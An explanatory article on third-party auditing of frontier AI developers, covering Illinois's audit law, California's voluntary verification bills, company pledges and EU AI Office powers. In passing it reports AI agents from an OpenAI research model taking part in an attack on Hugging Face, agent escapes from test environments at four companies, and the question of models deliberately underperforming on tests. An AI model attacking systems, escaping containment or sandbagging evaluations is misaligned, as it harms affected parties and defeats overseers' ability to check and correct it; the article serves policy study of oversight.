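The Californian audit would only have checked whether a company kept its own promises, and the attorney general would have received a summary rather than the report itself. But the auditor would have sent the summary directly, so the company could not have edited it.

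### Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois had the only US AI law that required third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

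Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer, defined as in California, to hire a third party every year from 1 January 2028 to audit its compliance. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict its note-taking.

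The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also name its staff, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe its methods and the kinds of information it reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

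This is a real advance on California, but the developer stands between the auditor and the state. It makes the redactions, and the Illinois emergency management agency and the attorney general receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions there too. (The legislators exempted any unredacted audit report held by officials from public-records requests, so they seem to have expected the state to obtain one sometimes.)

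The scope of the audit is partly unclear. It covers compliance with section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. An auditor could treat these rules as a checklist, and a company that had promised only to "consider" further safeguards would then pass easily. But section 10 also contains Illinois's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor who checked compliance with that ban thoroughly would have to examine whether the company's public claims about its models were true.

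Incident reporting is in section 15, so the audit covers it only to the extent that the company made commitments about it in its framework. This is odd, because Illinois will accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own only if the federal rule requires audits of incident reporting.

The deterrents are weak. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, as enacted, a company that skips its audit risks a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, and only the attorney general can sue. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days on one incident, so a thorough yearly audit of several models could easily cost more than the first fine. The penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor that signed a false report would risk just liability under general law and damage to its reputation.

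Illinois forbids a developer to withhold its auditor's fee because of an unwelcome finding, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. The state already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the act. It could have used those charges to pay the auditors and assigned them itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

### Voluntary checks in California, Washington and the companies

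A year after dropping its audits, California enacted two bills on independent evaluation. Newsom signed them on 9 September 2026, according to CIO Dive, a technology news site. Senate Bill 813 sets up a system of independent verification organisations, which can assess whether AI models and systems comply with state law. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity.

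SB 813's voluntary program takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. California's Government Operations Agency will run the program, set requirements for the verifiers' expertise and methods, and convene working groups to identify safety standards. An earlier version of the bill would have given this work to a new AI standards and safety commission, according to the California State Assembly.

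Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire a verifier. The laws may be most useful in combination with SB 53, because a large developer that promised in its framework to use one of the state's approved verifiers would be legally bound to do so. Developers don't have to make that promise, though one might be embarrassed into it if a rival did. A discussion draft in Congress called the Great American AI Act would go further by requiring large frontier developers to hire federally licensed verifiers, and Virginia has told its officials to study whether such a system would work, according to DLA Piper.

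Companies have also made their own promises. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed a self-policing accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

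An embedded evaluator, unlike one limited to seven agreed questions, could notice things that nobody had thought to ask about. But a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave, and might do so just when their findings became inconvenient. The most likely legal consequence of breaking a promise to host them would be a deception claim, if the company had told customers that outsiders were watching when they were not.

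### Europe's evaluators and inspectors

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by working groups under Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires each signatory to assess its own compliance with its framework at least once a year and to record any lapses and the reasons for them. The company must do this sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that its risks are no longer acceptable. The incident can involve another company's similar model, so the attack on Hugging Face could have obliged OpenAI's rivals to re-examine their own frameworks.

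Outsiders have a larger role in testing the models. Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must have qualified independent evaluators test it for systemic risks. The signatory can skip this step if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, it must give some independent evaluators free access for research.

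The exceptions are reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the company initially decides whether its new model resembles an old one and whether a candidate evaluator is qualified. A company that wanted to avoid outside testing would argue one of those points and have to defend the argument to the AI Office, which can read the Model Report and disagree.

The AI Office's strongest powers come from the AI Act and apply to providers whether or not they signed the Code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents. If those don't show whether a provider has complied, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through the programming interface or other technical means. It can then order the provider to comply, to reduce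 a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

No state has comparable powers. The Commission's powers were four months old at the start of December 2026, and no evaluation under them appears to be publicly known, so it is too early to tell how willing the Commission is to use them. It is also doubtful whether they cover unreleased models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could argue that the Commission had no right to test the research model behind the rest because that model was never on the market.

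A regulator with that right might still arrive too late to use it. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, which was sensible for security, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it.

### The case for disclosure first

Opponents of compulsory audits have a good case, beginning with the problem of standards. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which accountants developed for checking financial statements. These can help an auditor decide whether a company followed its own procedures, but they offer no guidance on whether a model failed a biology test because it couldn't do the task or because it deliberately underperformed.

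Skilled people are scarce too. A team of three needed three visits and an AI assistant to study less than a week of one company's records, and still could not check most of what the assistant told them. If legislators required full audits of every large developer tomorrow, some of the work would go to firms that can produce a signed report but know little about AI. Gujarat shows that such reports can be unreliable, and a reader who trusted an unreliable report would be worse off than one who knew that nobody had checked.

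Access also creates risks, because every outsider who sees a developer's weights, security arrangements or methods for eliciting weapons knowledge could lose or sell them. Illinois's rules on reading documents on the premises reduce the risk of leaks but slow the auditor's work. Outside testing has already gone wrong in another way. Irregular's misconfigured test environments were a common element in escapes at four companies.

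On this view, the state should first make companies disclose what they do, then use what it learns to decide what auditors should demand. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and hope it will produce the evidence for better policies. But they say California will also need to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and they want the state to develop a "robust verification ecosystem" alongside the evidence.

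The objections are strongest against audits that would certify a model as safe, and much weaker against checks of plain facts. An auditor with ordinary skills can establish whether an outside laboratory spent two weeks or two days on a model, whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, and whether staff closed a monitoring alert without investigating it. Many doubts about developers' reports concern such facts.

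Waiting to legislate also does little to produce auditors, because firms have no reason to train staff for work that no law requires. An early version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, giving firms more than four years' notice. Illinois has given them about eighteen months, which may be too short.

Legislators could also require an outside investigation after a serious incident, whether or not they require yearly audits. In a comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader criticised OpenAI, not the investigators, for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the law gives the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested compelling companies to grant it for incidents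 above a certain severity.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says such an inquiry would trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs, ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. It could take weeks or months. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded all three questions. An investigator with a legal right of access could ask them without the developer's permission and without worrying about being invited back.
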